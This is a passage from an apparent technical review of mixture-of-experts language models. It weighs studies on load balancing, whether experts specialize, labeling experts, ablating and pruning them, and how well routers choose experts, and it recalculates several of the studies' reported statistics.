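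Omi and colleagues also ran all the experts on the same tokens and measured how similar their outputs were, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The lowest similarity they recorded was 0.0028, compared with 0.0241 for the standard loss. They interpret this as less duplicated knowledge, but both numbers are close to zero, so the experts' outputs already had little in common under the standard loss. Experts that produce different outputs also aren't necessarily specialized by subject.

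Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (*MoE Routing Testbed*, 2026) built a test in which they could define good specialization beforehand. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with mostly different scripts, including German, Thai and Arabic. Each model had 32 experts and used four per token, so each language could have four experts of its own. For comparison, they also trained models with a fixed rule that reserved four experts for tokens typical of each language.

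The fixed rule, which divides the experts by language, worked best when it covered only about half of the tokens and left the rest, such as digits, punctuation and names, to the router. This version had a lower loss than every learned router tested, but applying the rule to all tokens gave the worst result of all.

The researchers then compared 98 combinations of balancing method, strength and number of sequences. They measured specialization as the share of each expert's language-specific tokens that came from its most common language, averaged over the experts. When they balanced each sequence separately, weaker balancing increased specialization but left some experts with few tokens. Balancing over more sequences reduced this trade-off, and with enough sequences all four methods worked well. A strict limit on how many tokens each expert could process prevented specialization and its benefits.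 Larger batches also helped a model with 9.6 billion parameters trained on ordinary text, especially on scientific papers and mathematics.

### Whether balancing works against the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues interpret the standing committees they described as a sign that models naturally concentrate their computation in a few experts. They suggest that load balancing "may be working against the model's natural optimization path" and so limiting performance. But they studied only finished models and did not train any with weaker balancing.

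Their measurements also don't show that the committees conflict with balancing. Balancing applies to the training text as a whole, while most of the measurements come from the last token of multiple-choice questions. An expert could receive a fifth of the routing weight on those tokens and still have an average load across the training text.

Training experiments support a narrower claim, that strong balancing does harm, especially over small batches. When Qiu and colleagues halved the strength of small-batch balancing, perplexity improved slightly, from 8.167 to 8.154. Reducing it further didn't help, but large-batch balancing gave a perplexity of 8.038. Falke and colleagues got their lowest losses from models whose experts were both evenly used and highly specialized. Ternovtsii and Bilak used a loss that penalized any expert whose share fell outside a set range, and perplexity kept improving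 as they lowered the upper limit toward an even share. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the committee argument, though their models were small.

A tendency to concentrate load on a few experts also isn't evidence that concentration is best for the model, since collapse also results from training without balancing. Some concentration may still be useful, and shared experts already provide it. To test whether more would help, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models and let a few routed experts in some of them take a much larger load.

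### Consequences for the subagent question

Load balancing rewards even use of the experts, regardless of what they do with their tokens. What an expert learns therefore depends partly on which tokens it received to keep the load even. In DeepSeek-V3, the hardware also limits which experts can work together. Each layer's 256 routed experts sit on eight machines, and a token can go to at most four of those machines. The router adds up the two highest expert scores on each machine and keeps the four machines with the highest totals. An expert with one of the eight highest scores in the layer may therefore not receive the token because the other experts on its machine scored low.

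Experts that specialize only weakly by subject in a balanced model might specialize more under looser balancing. Qiu and colleagues trained models with the same architecture and text, and specialization differed clearly depending on how many sequences were balanced together. The results from Mixtral and similar models are therefore limited evidence against specialist experts, though even specialist experts wouldn't necessarily be subagents.

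Balancing makes it harder for an expert to have a narrow role that the model rarely needs. The average routed expert in DeepSeek-V3 handles about 3% of the tokens in its layer, and the model's balancing biases push every expert toward that figure. Suppose one token in 1,000 came from a situation that called for caution, and a single expert received all such tokens. About 97% of that expert's tokens would still come from other situations, so a list of its typical inputs would probably not reveal the role.

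## Reading what an expert adds to the model's output

An expert the router selects may still add almost nothing to the model's output. Most of the tests so far recorded which experts run on which tokens, so they show what an expert receives but not what it does with it. An expert could perform one clear operation on a mixed set of tokens, or several unrelated operations on Python code alone. Finding out what an expert does requires looking at the vector it returns.

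### Measuring an expert's contribution

The layer multiplies each selected expert's output by its router weight before adding it to the residual stream. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, therefore measure an expert's contribution on a token x as

contribution = gᵢ(x) × ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

where gᵢ(x) is the router weight and ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ is the norm, or length, of the vector the expert returns. Suppose one expert has a weight of 0.6 and returns a vector of length 0.5, while another has a weight of 0.1 and returns a vector of length 8. Their contributions are 0.3 and 0.8, so the expert with the lower router weight changes the residual stream more. The committee study by Wang, Xu and colleagues ranked experts by router weight alone, so a committee's share of the weight could be quite different from its share of the actual change.

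The norm gives the size of the change but not its direction. To interpret the direction, researchers project the expert's output onto the vocabulary. At the end of the model, a matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state into one score per possible next token. It has one column uₜ for each token t, and the token's score is the dot product of uₜ with the hidden state. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the vector v that an expert adds makes its own contribution to every token's score:

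score added to token t = v · uₜ

If an expert adds v = (3, −1) to the hidden state, and the unembedding matrix's columns for "room" and "house" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the expert raises the score of "room" by 3 and lowers the score of "house" by 1. Listing the tokens with the highest added scores is called the logit lens. Models also rescale the hidden state before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. When Herbst and colleagues measure an expert's effect on one token, they replace this rescaling with a linear approximation so that the experts' contributions can still be added together.

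The projection captures only an expert's direct effect on the next token. Later layers also process the vector, and an early expert may matter mostly through its effect on those layers. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that projections from early layers are noisy. In one of their examples, an expert in OLMoE's second layer runs on chemical endings such as "amine" and promotes "iaz", "endar" and "uba". They interpret these tokens as pieces for building rare chemical terms, but in such an early layer the tokens could easily be noise.

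### Single neurons that track a concept

Many neurons in ordinary feed-forward networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Herbst and colleagues compared six mixture-of-experts models with six ordinary ones to test whether neurons inside experts are less polysemantic.

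They used 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX fractions, function calls in code and words in capitals. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it. They then picked the k neurons whose average activity differed most between examples and non-examples, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on those neurons alone. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true examples that get a "yes"):

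F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In mixture-of-experts models, a probe on one neuron often did nearly as well as a probe on 64, while single neurons in ordinary models did much worse. OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, also beat an ordinary model from the same family that uses seven billion. The advantage was smaller for Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, than for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth.

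However, the method somewhat favors the mixtures. Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any layer and any expert, which gave them about a million expert neurons to choose from in OLMoE, compared with about 350,000 neurons in the ordinary model. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it, so the examples were already partly sorted. They describe balancing the examples before this filter, so the tokens that reached an expert could still be unbalanced. If 90% of them were examples of the concept, a probe that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.95.

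The results are good evidence that mixtures contain some very clean neurons, but weaker evidence about the typical neuron. They also don't show that experts are coherent, because an expert could have one neuron that responds only to verbs, another only to LaTeX and a third only to capital letters.

### Labeling experts by their strongest effects

Herbst and colleagues next labeled whole experts. They ran two million tokens from the Pile through each model in 32-token excerpts and, for each expert, kept the 40 excerpts with the highest peaks in its contribution. A language model received 20 of these, along with the tokens the expert promoted most at each peak, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. A second language model received the label, ten more of the expert's top excerpts and ten excerpts from other experts in the same layer, and judged which excerpts fit the label.

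The researchers did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, more than 1,000 experts in total. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and labels for Qwen3 experts often exceeded 0.9.

The clearest example is an expert in OLMoE's last layer that contributes most inside dense LaTeX formulas, where it promotes closing braces. Its label was correct for every excerpt. Another OLMoE expert completes role-playing game jargon, promoting words like "raid", "spell" and "dungeon". A late Qwen3 expert responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. There are also experts for patents and legal citations, and for the words that follow "and" or "or". Herbst and colleagues call experts subroutines and conclude that they are narrow task specialists, which neither cover a broad field such as biology nor respond only to particular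 tokens.

The researchers examined five labels that failed, usually because they were too narrow. One OLMoE expert got a label about completing abbreviations because 11 of its 20 excerpts contained "i.e.". The other excerpts included the starts of "Answers" and "jungle", file paths and web addresses. One Qwen3 expert got a label about philosophical, legal and logical propositions, apparently because its excerpts mentioned Murphy's law and Socrates. The expert activates on explanations and causal reasoning about all kinds of subjects, and the tokens it promotes are almost all Chinese.

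To check whether the labels predict an expert's effect, Herbst and colleagues used them to write new sentences. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the last "the" and the target is "room". They tested ten random experts in each of three OLMoE layers, with 20 sentences per expert, and ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each one added to the target's score. In most cases the labeled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router selected it 20% of the time.

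Two of these numbers are weak evidence. OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per token and the other 56 add nothing, so any selected expert that raises the target's score at all ranks in the top eight. The average expert is inactive for 87.5% of tokens, so being absent from 80% of unrelated sentences is no better than chance. The useful findings are that the router consistently selected the expert on sentences written for it, and that the expert often ranked first. These findings show that the labels can predict new cases, although the test measures only an expert's direct effect on the target and doesn't involve removing the expert.

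### Broad and narrow specialization

Labels depend on the language model that writes them, so Herbst and colleagues also measured specialization without labels. They grouped the vocabulary into clusters of related tokens, from ten broad clusters to 5,000 narrow ones, such as one about bees and honey. For each OLMoE expert, they compared how the tokens it received were distributed across the clusters with the average for its layer, and did the same for the tokens it promoted. The score for this difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here scaled from 0 (no difference from the layer) to 1. They subtracted the score an expert with randomly drawn tokens would get.

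| OLMoE expert | Tokens received, 10 clusters | Tokens received, 5,000 clusters | Tokens promoted, 10 clusters | Tokens promoted, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes LaTeX brackets | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Completes role-playing-game terms | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Handles fragments of Asian and African names | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

In the late layers, the scores for promoted tokens were generally much higher with 5,000 clusters than with ten. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But scores tend to rise with the number of clusters whatever the expert does, because merging clusters can only hide differences between them.

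Suppose a layer as a whole promotes the tokens "}", "]", "salt" and "pepper" equally, but one of its experts promotes only "}" and "salt", each half the time. With two broad clusters, brackets and seasonings, the expert matches the layer's average exactly and scores 0. With four clusters of one token each, it scores 0.31. The higher score is correct because the expert promotes an unusual set of tokens, but those tokens are unrelated. A high score on narrow clusters is therefore equally consistent with an expert that has one narrow role and an expert that has several unrelated ones.

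The low scores for received tokens also suggest that experts often process text their labels don't describe. The LaTeX expert receives almost the same mix of tokens as its layer does on average, so it must often run outside formulas. An average OLMoE expert would process about 250,000 of the two million tokens, but its label comes from the 20 excerpts where its contribution was largest, so the label is weak evidence of what the expert does the rest of the time.

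### Experts with several unrelated roles

Lasy and colleagues studied what makes the router select an expert across ordinary text and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that experts, like many neurons, are polysemantic, meaning that each one usually serves a collection of narrow, largely unrelated topics.

They began with the features that sparse autoencoders had found in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, and estimated how much each feature helped to get an expert selected. An expert runs only if its router score hᵢ exceeds a threshold τᵢ, which is the k-th highest score among all the other experts. The expert's margin is

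mᵢ = hᵢ − τᵢ

If an expert's score is 2.0 and the threshold is 1.7, the margin is 0.3. Without a feature that contributes 0.5 to that margin, the expert would have fallen below the threshold. For each feature, Lasy and colleagues took the average positive contribution on tokens where the expert ran and subtracted the average on tokens where it didn't. They kept the 20 features with the largest differences.

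A language model then described every feature in words, and the researchers grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert served a single coherent domain, its 20 features should all be in one cluster. If the features were random, they would fall into about

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters, where (49/50)²⁰ is the chance that all 20 miss a given cluster. The actual average was 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE's last layer. Experts are therefore somewhat more coherent than a random collection, but a long way from having one topic.

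One expert handled both C preprocessor directives (lines in a C program that begin with "#") and herbs and spices. Another, in the middle of gpt-oss-20b, was active on words for injuries such as "bruised" and "blister", the punctuation of code and legal citations, the ends of brand names, and the words "diode" and "resistor".

The prediction of one cluster seems too strict. An expert that specializes in medicine could have features for drugs, bones and hospital names that belong to different clusters. The clusters also reflect what the descriptions are about, so an expert that closes brackets in code, formulas and citations could look scattered while doing a single job. On the other hand, the figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. Random features would fall into fewer clusters if the sizes were unequal, so the real experts may be closer to random than they appear.

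Lasy and colleagues also tried to predict routing in gpt-oss-20b from a limited number of the features active on each token. In layer 20, the average F1 rose from 0.28 with one feature to 0.79 with 128. Routing depends on many features, but it would also do so if an autoencoder had split one broad concept into many small ones.

Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why training might produce such experts. The first is that it could reduce interference. If an expert uses the same neurons for two topics that often appear together, the signals for one can disrupt the other. Topics that rarely appear together can share neurons more safely, since usually only one is present. A router that sends C code and recipes to the same expert would therefore cause less interference than one that sends it two kinds of C code. This argument is an analogy with earlier work on superposition in small networks,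 and they didn't train any models to test it. If it is right, topics that share an expert should appear together less often than chance, which researchers could check.

Their other reason is load balancing. Experiments by Qiu and colleagues suggest that when batches are small, it gives every expert a piece of every subject. It is less clear that this applies to OLMoE, which trained on batches of four million tokens. Such a batch can hold 1,000 documents of 4,000 tokens each, so it would normally cover many subjects. The argument would still apply if the software balanced smaller parts of the batch separately.

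### Why the two studies' scores differ

Lasy and colleagues used these features to write their own descriptions of experts, a method they call RouterInterp. For each expert, they gave a language model text where one of 45 features was active, some of it from tokens that went to the expert and some from tokens that didn't, and had it describe when the expert runs. The descriptions averaged an F1 of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. When the researchers tested Herbst and colleagues' method the same way, it scored 0.38 and 0.31, far below the original 0.8. On OLMoE it did worse than a list of the 100 tokens that each expert received most often, which scored 0.34.

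Much of the difference comes from the mix of test examples. Herbst and colleagues used ten excerpts that belonged to the expert and ten that didn't. Lasy and colleagues used 15 and 85, because an average expert in these models runs on about 12.5% of tokens. Someone who always answers "active" finds every true case, so recall is 1, and precision equals the share of true cases. The F1 is then

- 2 × 0.50 × 1 / (0.50 + 1) = 0.67 when half of the examples are true cases
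- 2 × 0.15 × 1 / (0.15 + 1) = 0.26 when 15% are

A score of 0.8 is therefore closer to a useless answer's score than it sounds. The change in balance also lowers the scores of good labels. Suppose a label leads to the right answer for 80% of true cases and 80% of the others. On a balanced test, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. With 15 true cases and 85 others, it produces 12 true positives and 17 false positives, so its precision drops to 12/29 = 0.41 and F1 to 0.55.

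The same calculation works in reverse. RouterInterp's average precision and recall on gpt-oss-20b were about 0.47 and 0.64, so it wrongly accepted about 13% of the other examples. On a balanced test, its precision would be 0.64/(0.64 + 0.13) ≈ 0.83 and its F1 about 0.72. This estimate is approximate because it uses averages over many experts, but it shows that a method scoring around 0.5 in one study could score above 0.7 in the other.

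Balance doesn't explain the whole difference, because the label in the example still scores 0.55, much more than Herbst and colleagues' method did. The choice of true cases probably matters as much. Herbst and colleagues drew theirs from the excerpts with the expert's largest contributions, while Lasy and colleagues used any text with a token that the router sent to the expert. A label based on the most extreme cases can fit other extreme cases well and fail on ordinary ones. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored exactly zero. Herbst and colleagues found that their own failed labels were also too narrow.

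The retest also used a stricter judge, which rejected examples that shared only a word or a broad subject with the label. It compared labels of at most 12 words with descriptions that could list many separate uses. If experts have many uses, longer descriptions are more accurate, but a reader learns less from each one about what the expert is for.

Herbst and colleagues' evidence still supports the claim that a short label usually identifies an expert at the moments when it changes the residual stream most, but it doesn't support a claim about everything the expert does. Lasy and colleagues can claim that no single topic explains when the router selects an expert, at least in the two models they studied. But even their best descriptions miss about a third of the true cases on gpt-oss-20b, and they describe when an expert runs, not what it adds.

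Both claims could be true of the same expert. It might run on spices, preprocessor directives and ten other kinds of token but make a large contribution on only one. Researchers could test this by sorting all of an expert's tokens by the size of its contribution and checking how far down the list the short label still fits. The other uses would matter little if the label covered 90% of the expert's total contribution, but a label that covered only 5% would describe a small and unrepresentative part of what the expert does.

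### Neurons inside mixed experts

The neuron study by Zhou and colleagues helps explain how experts can be mixed without being random. The same experts contained important neurons for several domains, but different domains shared only 15–24% of those neurons, a much smaller share than two samples from the same domain did.

Routing alone could produce some of this pattern, since a neuron can contribute only when its expert runs. To see how much, Zhou and colleagues calculated how far the top neurons for different domains would overlap if each expert's neurons kept the same order of importance in every domain. Suppose an expert has 100 of the top neurons for medicine and 60 of those for code. If the order were the same, all 60 would also be among the 100. Across all the experts, this gives an expected overlap of 29–49%, depending on the model. The real overlap was about half that. Different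 domains therefore use different neurons even when they use the same expert.

Their test on shared vocabulary supports the same conclusion. Only 6 to 11 tokens, depending on the model, appeared in every sample, and they made up 9–16% of the text. On these tokens, the overlap between domains rose (from 24% to 48% in OLMoE), but the overlap within domains also rose, leaving 74–91% of the original gap between the two. The models evidently use different neurons for the same common token in a medical text and in a program, though the format of the texts may be part of the reason.

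An expert's neurons are only loosely related to its routing. For each domain and layer, Zhou and colleagues ranked the experts by how overrepresented the domain's own neurons were in each, and again by how strongly the router preferred them for that domain. The median correlation between the rankings ranged from 0.37 in Qwen1.5-MoE to 0.67 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The rankings correlate partly because a neuron builds up a higher score if its expert processes more tokens. Correcting for this lowered the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.38.

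An expert's internal organization can also change while its workload stays about the same. In OLMoE, Zhou and colleagues found many points during training where no more than 5% of the load moved between experts, but the ranking of neurons by importance changed noticeably. The correlation between the first and last rankings in pretraining was only 0.34. Stable routing is therefore not good evidence that an expert has kept the same role.

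### Whether an expert has one coherent role

One of the five checks for a subagent was whether an expert has one coherent role. Evidence from OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b suggests that most experts fail it. A few may pass, such as the expert for closing LaTeX brackets, but even that one runs on many tokens outside formulas. The hypothetical caution expert that also processes closing brackets and Portuguese verb endings now looks fairly typical. Someone who found an expert active during refusals would have to assume that it also had other jobs.

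An expert with mixed inputs could still behave like a specialized subagent if those inputs need the same processing. Lasy and colleagues ask whether the router groups tokens by similar content or by the similar processing they need. Spices and preprocessor directives might both need the same operation, and an expert with a goal would also run in situations that look unrelated but bear on the same outcome. Researchers could test this by comparing the vectors an expert adds each time it runs. If the vectors pointed in similar directions, the expert would have one role despite its mixed inputs. Zhou and colleagues' results make this less likely as a general rule, because the neurons that contribute most to an expert's output differ between domains.

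The answer could also differ for larger models. Herbst and colleagues found that labels fit best in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 6% of its experts for each token, and they expect experts to become more coherent as this share falls. Both models that Lasy and colleagues studied use 12.5%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 use less than 2%. With more experts per layer, each expert has to cover fewer topics. But Herbst and colleagues compared labels in only three models, which differ in many other ways. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* also reports that specialization rises and falls during training instead of increasing steadily as a model gets better at predicting text.

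The expert may be the wrong unit of analysis. Developers choose the number and size of experts partly to suit their hardware, and there is no obvious reason training would give each one a single job. Neurons and sparse autoencoder features have clearer roles, but they are even less plausible as subagents. A single neuron, for example, computes one number and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number.

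Lasy and colleagues suggest looking instead at the group of experts that the router selects together, or at the path a token takes through the layers. Even gpt-oss-20b can choose 35,960 different groups of four experts in a single layer, so groups could have much more specific roles than single experts do. Ye and colleagues found that tokens with similar routes often have a similar function, which is some evidence for this. But a group or path exists only while the model processes one token, and the next token may take a different one. To count as a subagent, a group or path would have to recur whenever the same goal was relevant and have the same kind of effect each time.

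## Removing or forcing experts to see what depends on them

An expert's output shows what the expert adds, but not whether the model's predictions depend on it. Other experts may add much the same thing, or later layers may not use it. To find out, researchers change which experts run and measure the effect on the predictions.

### Ways to intervene

Researchers commonly delete an expert either by setting its output to zero or by blocking the router from selecting it. In the earlier example, a layer has four experts, k = 2 and logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Expert 1 returns (4, 0), expert 2 returns (0, 2), and the layer's output is (2.92, 0.54). If researchers set expert 1's output to zero, the layer returns 0.27 × (0, 2) = (0, 0.54). If they instead block the router from selecting expert 1, expert 3 takes its place. The weights become 0.73 for expert 2 and 0.27 for expert 3, so if expert 3 returns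 (3, 0), the output is (0.81, 1.46). Zeroing tests whether the model can do without expert 1's contribution, while blocking tests whether another expert can replace it. Blocking also has the unintended effect of raising expert 2's weight from 0.27 to 0.73.

The method used to remove experts can itself cause a large drop in accuracy. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, removed the same experts in different ways. They tested OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the selected experts' weights normally add up to less than 1. Rescaling the surviving weights as if the removed experts had never existed lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 8.5 percentage points, compared with leaving their scale unchanged.

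Researchers can also force an expert to run or strengthen its output, as in the experiments that steered middle-layer routing toward experts used for English. *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (2025) reports that strengthening two experts linked to reasoning, with a multiplier of 64, improved the results of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B on competition mathematics, while strengthening two random experts made little difference. This shows that more output from those experts can help, but a multiplier of 64 is far outside normal use, so the result is weak evidence of what the experts ordinarily do.

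A third option is to replace the whole group of experts the router selected with another group of the same size. The amount of computation stays the same, so this tests how good the router's choice was.

### Why damage doesn't reveal a role

Deleting a single expert can sharply change a particular prediction. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, zeroing one expert in one layer lowered the probability of "brain" as the next word after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This shows that the expert contributes to this prediction, but not that it specializes in medicine, since it might contribute as much to text about recipes or tax law.

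Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, illustrated the same problem with a simulated chip from early home computers. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others stopped none. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that happen to matter for that game, but a researcher might mistake one for a "Donkey Kong transistor".

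The results of removing an expert are easy to misread, because each expert seems to have several unrelated uses. To show that an expert serves only one ability, a researcher has to test other abilities too, and compare the damage with the damage from removing random experts. If removing an expert does no damage, the model may still have been using it, because another expert may have taken over.

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) used both controls to test Command A+, a Cohere model with 128 experts per layer. They chose six families of 16 experts that the router favored for particular kinds of text, and wrote down their predictions before removing any. A family counted as a separate module if removing it did more damage than removing 16 random experts and if the worst damage to other kinds of text was at most a third of the damage to its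 own. The table shows the increase in next-token loss.

| Family removed | Increase on its own text | Threshold from random removals | Largest increase on related text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
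| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

Five of the six families passed the random-removal threshold, so they matter for their own text. But once the researchers allowed for statistical uncertainty, only the Arabic family was clearly selective. The mathematics family looked fairly selective in the table, but when the model had to solve problems, removing that family lowered the score by 16 percentage points in mathematics and 11 on general questions. Those tests had only 25 and 80 questions, respectively.

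Even the Arabic result is limited, because the table compares languages only with other languages, so the Arabic experts could also be important for code. The families seem to be sets of expert numbers that the researchers removed from every layer at once. Expert numbers don't correspond across layers, so this grouping could have hidden cleaner modules.

### Whether heavily used experts matter more

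Studies of routing often assume that an expert the router selects often, or gives a high weight, is important. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested this in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They calculated four statistics for each expert over a collection of Wikipedia text:

- how often the router selects it
- its average routing weight when it runs
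- the average size of its output
- how much its output varies

They tested each statistic in five layers of each model, which makes 60 tests. Each test used 200 tokens. For each token, they ranked the experts that were running by the statistic, zeroed the highest-ranked one, and measured the change in next-token loss:

importance of expert i = loss without expert i − normal loss

Engmann and colleagues then did the same for the lowest-ranked expert. If the statistic indicates importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should usually do more damage. They expressed the difference as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation across tokens. Every value was below 0.23, and none of the 60 comparisons met their standard for a reliable effect, which required two statistical tests to agree.

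As a control, they ranked the experts by the routing weight for that token instead of an average over the whole collection. They accepted one effect from this control, in OLMoE's last layer (d = 0.231, p = 0.0013), and take it as evidence that their method could have detected a real relationship. But the second test gave p = 0.019 for this effect, above their limit of 0.01, so by the same standard they should have rejected it too. One of the effects they did reject, for variation in output in Qwen's last layer, was almost as large (d = 0.222).

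The results are also more consistent in direction than the paper suggests. Removing the higher-ranked expert did more damage in 44 of the 60 tests, including 14 of the 15 that used the size of the output. The tests overlap too much to treat as 60 independent results, but a weak relationship seems more likely than none. Even so, a weak relationship would help little more than none in working out what experts do.

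Engmann and colleagues also removed several experts at once from OLMoE, which uses eight per token. Removing the seven with the highest weights from a single layer raised the average loss by no more than 0.083 in the five early and middle layers they tested, but by 0.431 in the last layer. Even there, the removal had little effect on most tokens, with a median increase below 0.02, but it raised the loss by at least 2.6 for the worst-affected 5%.

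### Comparing the router's choice with alternatives

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested how well the router chooses experts. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve difficult mathematics problems and kept the solutions with correct answers. For each token in a solution, they compared the eight experts that the router selected in the last layer with 32 alternative groups of eight, formed by adding random noise to the router's scores and choosing from its 32 highest-scoring experts. They scored each group by the probability that the model then gave to the solution's actual next token.

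Yoon and colleagues sorted the tokens by the average probability under the alternatives.

| | Confident (above 90%) | Ambiguous (50–90%) | Fragile (50% or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability with the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best group | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| How often the router's choice was best | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

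On confident tokens, the router's choice was often the best of the 33 groups, but the choice hardly mattered because nearly every group gave the right token a very high probability. On fragile tokens, where the choice mattered most, the router's choice was the best 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% for a random choice.

The router's choice was still among the ten best groups for 36.7% of fragile tokens, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance. A likely explanation is that the noise produces unusual groups, some very good and some very bad, while the router's choice lies near the middle. The 20-point gap also exaggerates what a better router could achieve, because the researchers picked the best group after seeing which token came next. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that some of those tokens may have been lucky choices by the model.

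The pattern was similar in the first and middle layers, and in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. OLMoE's router did somewhat better. It chose the best group for 6.4% of fragile tokens and one of the ten best for 59%, so its choices for these tokens were still informative.

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to training. Write L for the next-token loss, and y for the layer's output. For a selected expert j, the effect of a small increase in its score hⱼ on the loss is

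∂L/∂hⱼ = gⱼ ∇L · (Eⱼ(x) − y)

where ∇L is the direction in which changing y would raise the loss fastest. If expert j's output differs from the combined output in a direction that lowers the loss, the result is negative and training raises the expert's score. For an expert that didn't run, the effect is zero, so training has no information about whether it would have done better on that token. Load balancing doesn't supply this information either, since it depends only on how often the router uses each expert.

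The researchers tested whether the router could learn to choose better experts. They retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to prefer groups of experts that had lowered the loss. Both Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b improved slightly on competition mathematics. Since the experts had not changed, some of the original errors came from the choice of experts rather than from the experts' abilities.

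A manager is therefore a poor analogy for the router. A good manager's choices should matter most on hard jobs, but on hard tokens most of these routers chose little better than a random draw from plausible candidates. The routers may still be useful for ruling out unsuitable experts, since the alternatives were all based on the routers' own scores.

### Removing many experts at once

Developers prune experts, meaning they remove them permanently, to save memory. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) scored each expert by its average contribution on the tokens where it ran, the same measure Herbst and colleagues used. They then removed the lowest-scoring half of the experts in every layer, without further training. The table shows two large models' scores in percent. One of the models is Kimi-K2, a predecessor of Kimi K3.

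| | Short coding tasks | Repairing real software | Using tools | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, all experts | 63.6 | 54.0 | 69.0 | 75.0 |
| Half removed by contribution | 61.9 | 52.2 | 67.4 | 69.2 |
| Half removed by frequency of use | 1.0 | 0.0 | 19.7 | 50.6 |
| Kimi-K2, all experts | 63.1 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 78.0 |
| Half removed by contribution | 62.4 | 57.6 | 56.4 | 64.3 |
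| Half removed by frequency of use | 5.6 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 43.9 |

Both models kept nearly all their coding ability without half of their experts, but this depended heavily on which half was removed. These results show that the method of choosing experts to prune matters when half are removed at once. Engmann and colleagues argue that most such methods are interchangeable because the experts are so redundant, but their experiment removed experts for one token in one layer, so every other layer could compensate.

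When Lasby and colleagues chose experts for removal by scoring them on general web text instead of code, coding accuracy collapsed, in some cases to zero. Some experts therefore matter much more for code than for ordinary text, even if they also have other uses.

A pruned model can score well on some tests even if the removed experts mattered for others. In *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026), five methods each removed 10% of the experts from Qwen3.5-122B. The model scored 91% on school mathematics before pruning and 85–91% after, but its score on a test of factual recall fell from 30% to 16–21%. Ali and colleagues replaced a quarter of the experts in three models with fixed vectors, each equal to the removed expert's average output. The models kept 92–97% of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions but only 5–65% on school mathematics and 0–17%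 on coding. In *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026), gpt-oss-20b kept about 84% of its performance after losing a random half of its experts, but such results are hard to interpret because several of the tests were multiple-choice.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found an especially large difference between processing prompts and generating responses. In the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, they kept only the 12 experts out of 32 that the model used most on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics, but it rose substantially when they included the model's responses. They suspect that while gpt-oss-20b processes a prompt, its last layers are already preparing the fixed opening of its response, which needs the same few experts whatever the topic. Testing only on prompts would therefore have made the other 20 experts seem unnecessary,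 even though the model needs them to generate responses.

Whole experts may also be the wrong thing to remove. Zhou and colleagues pruned individual neurons across all the experts and got results competitive with pruning whole experts.

### Super experts

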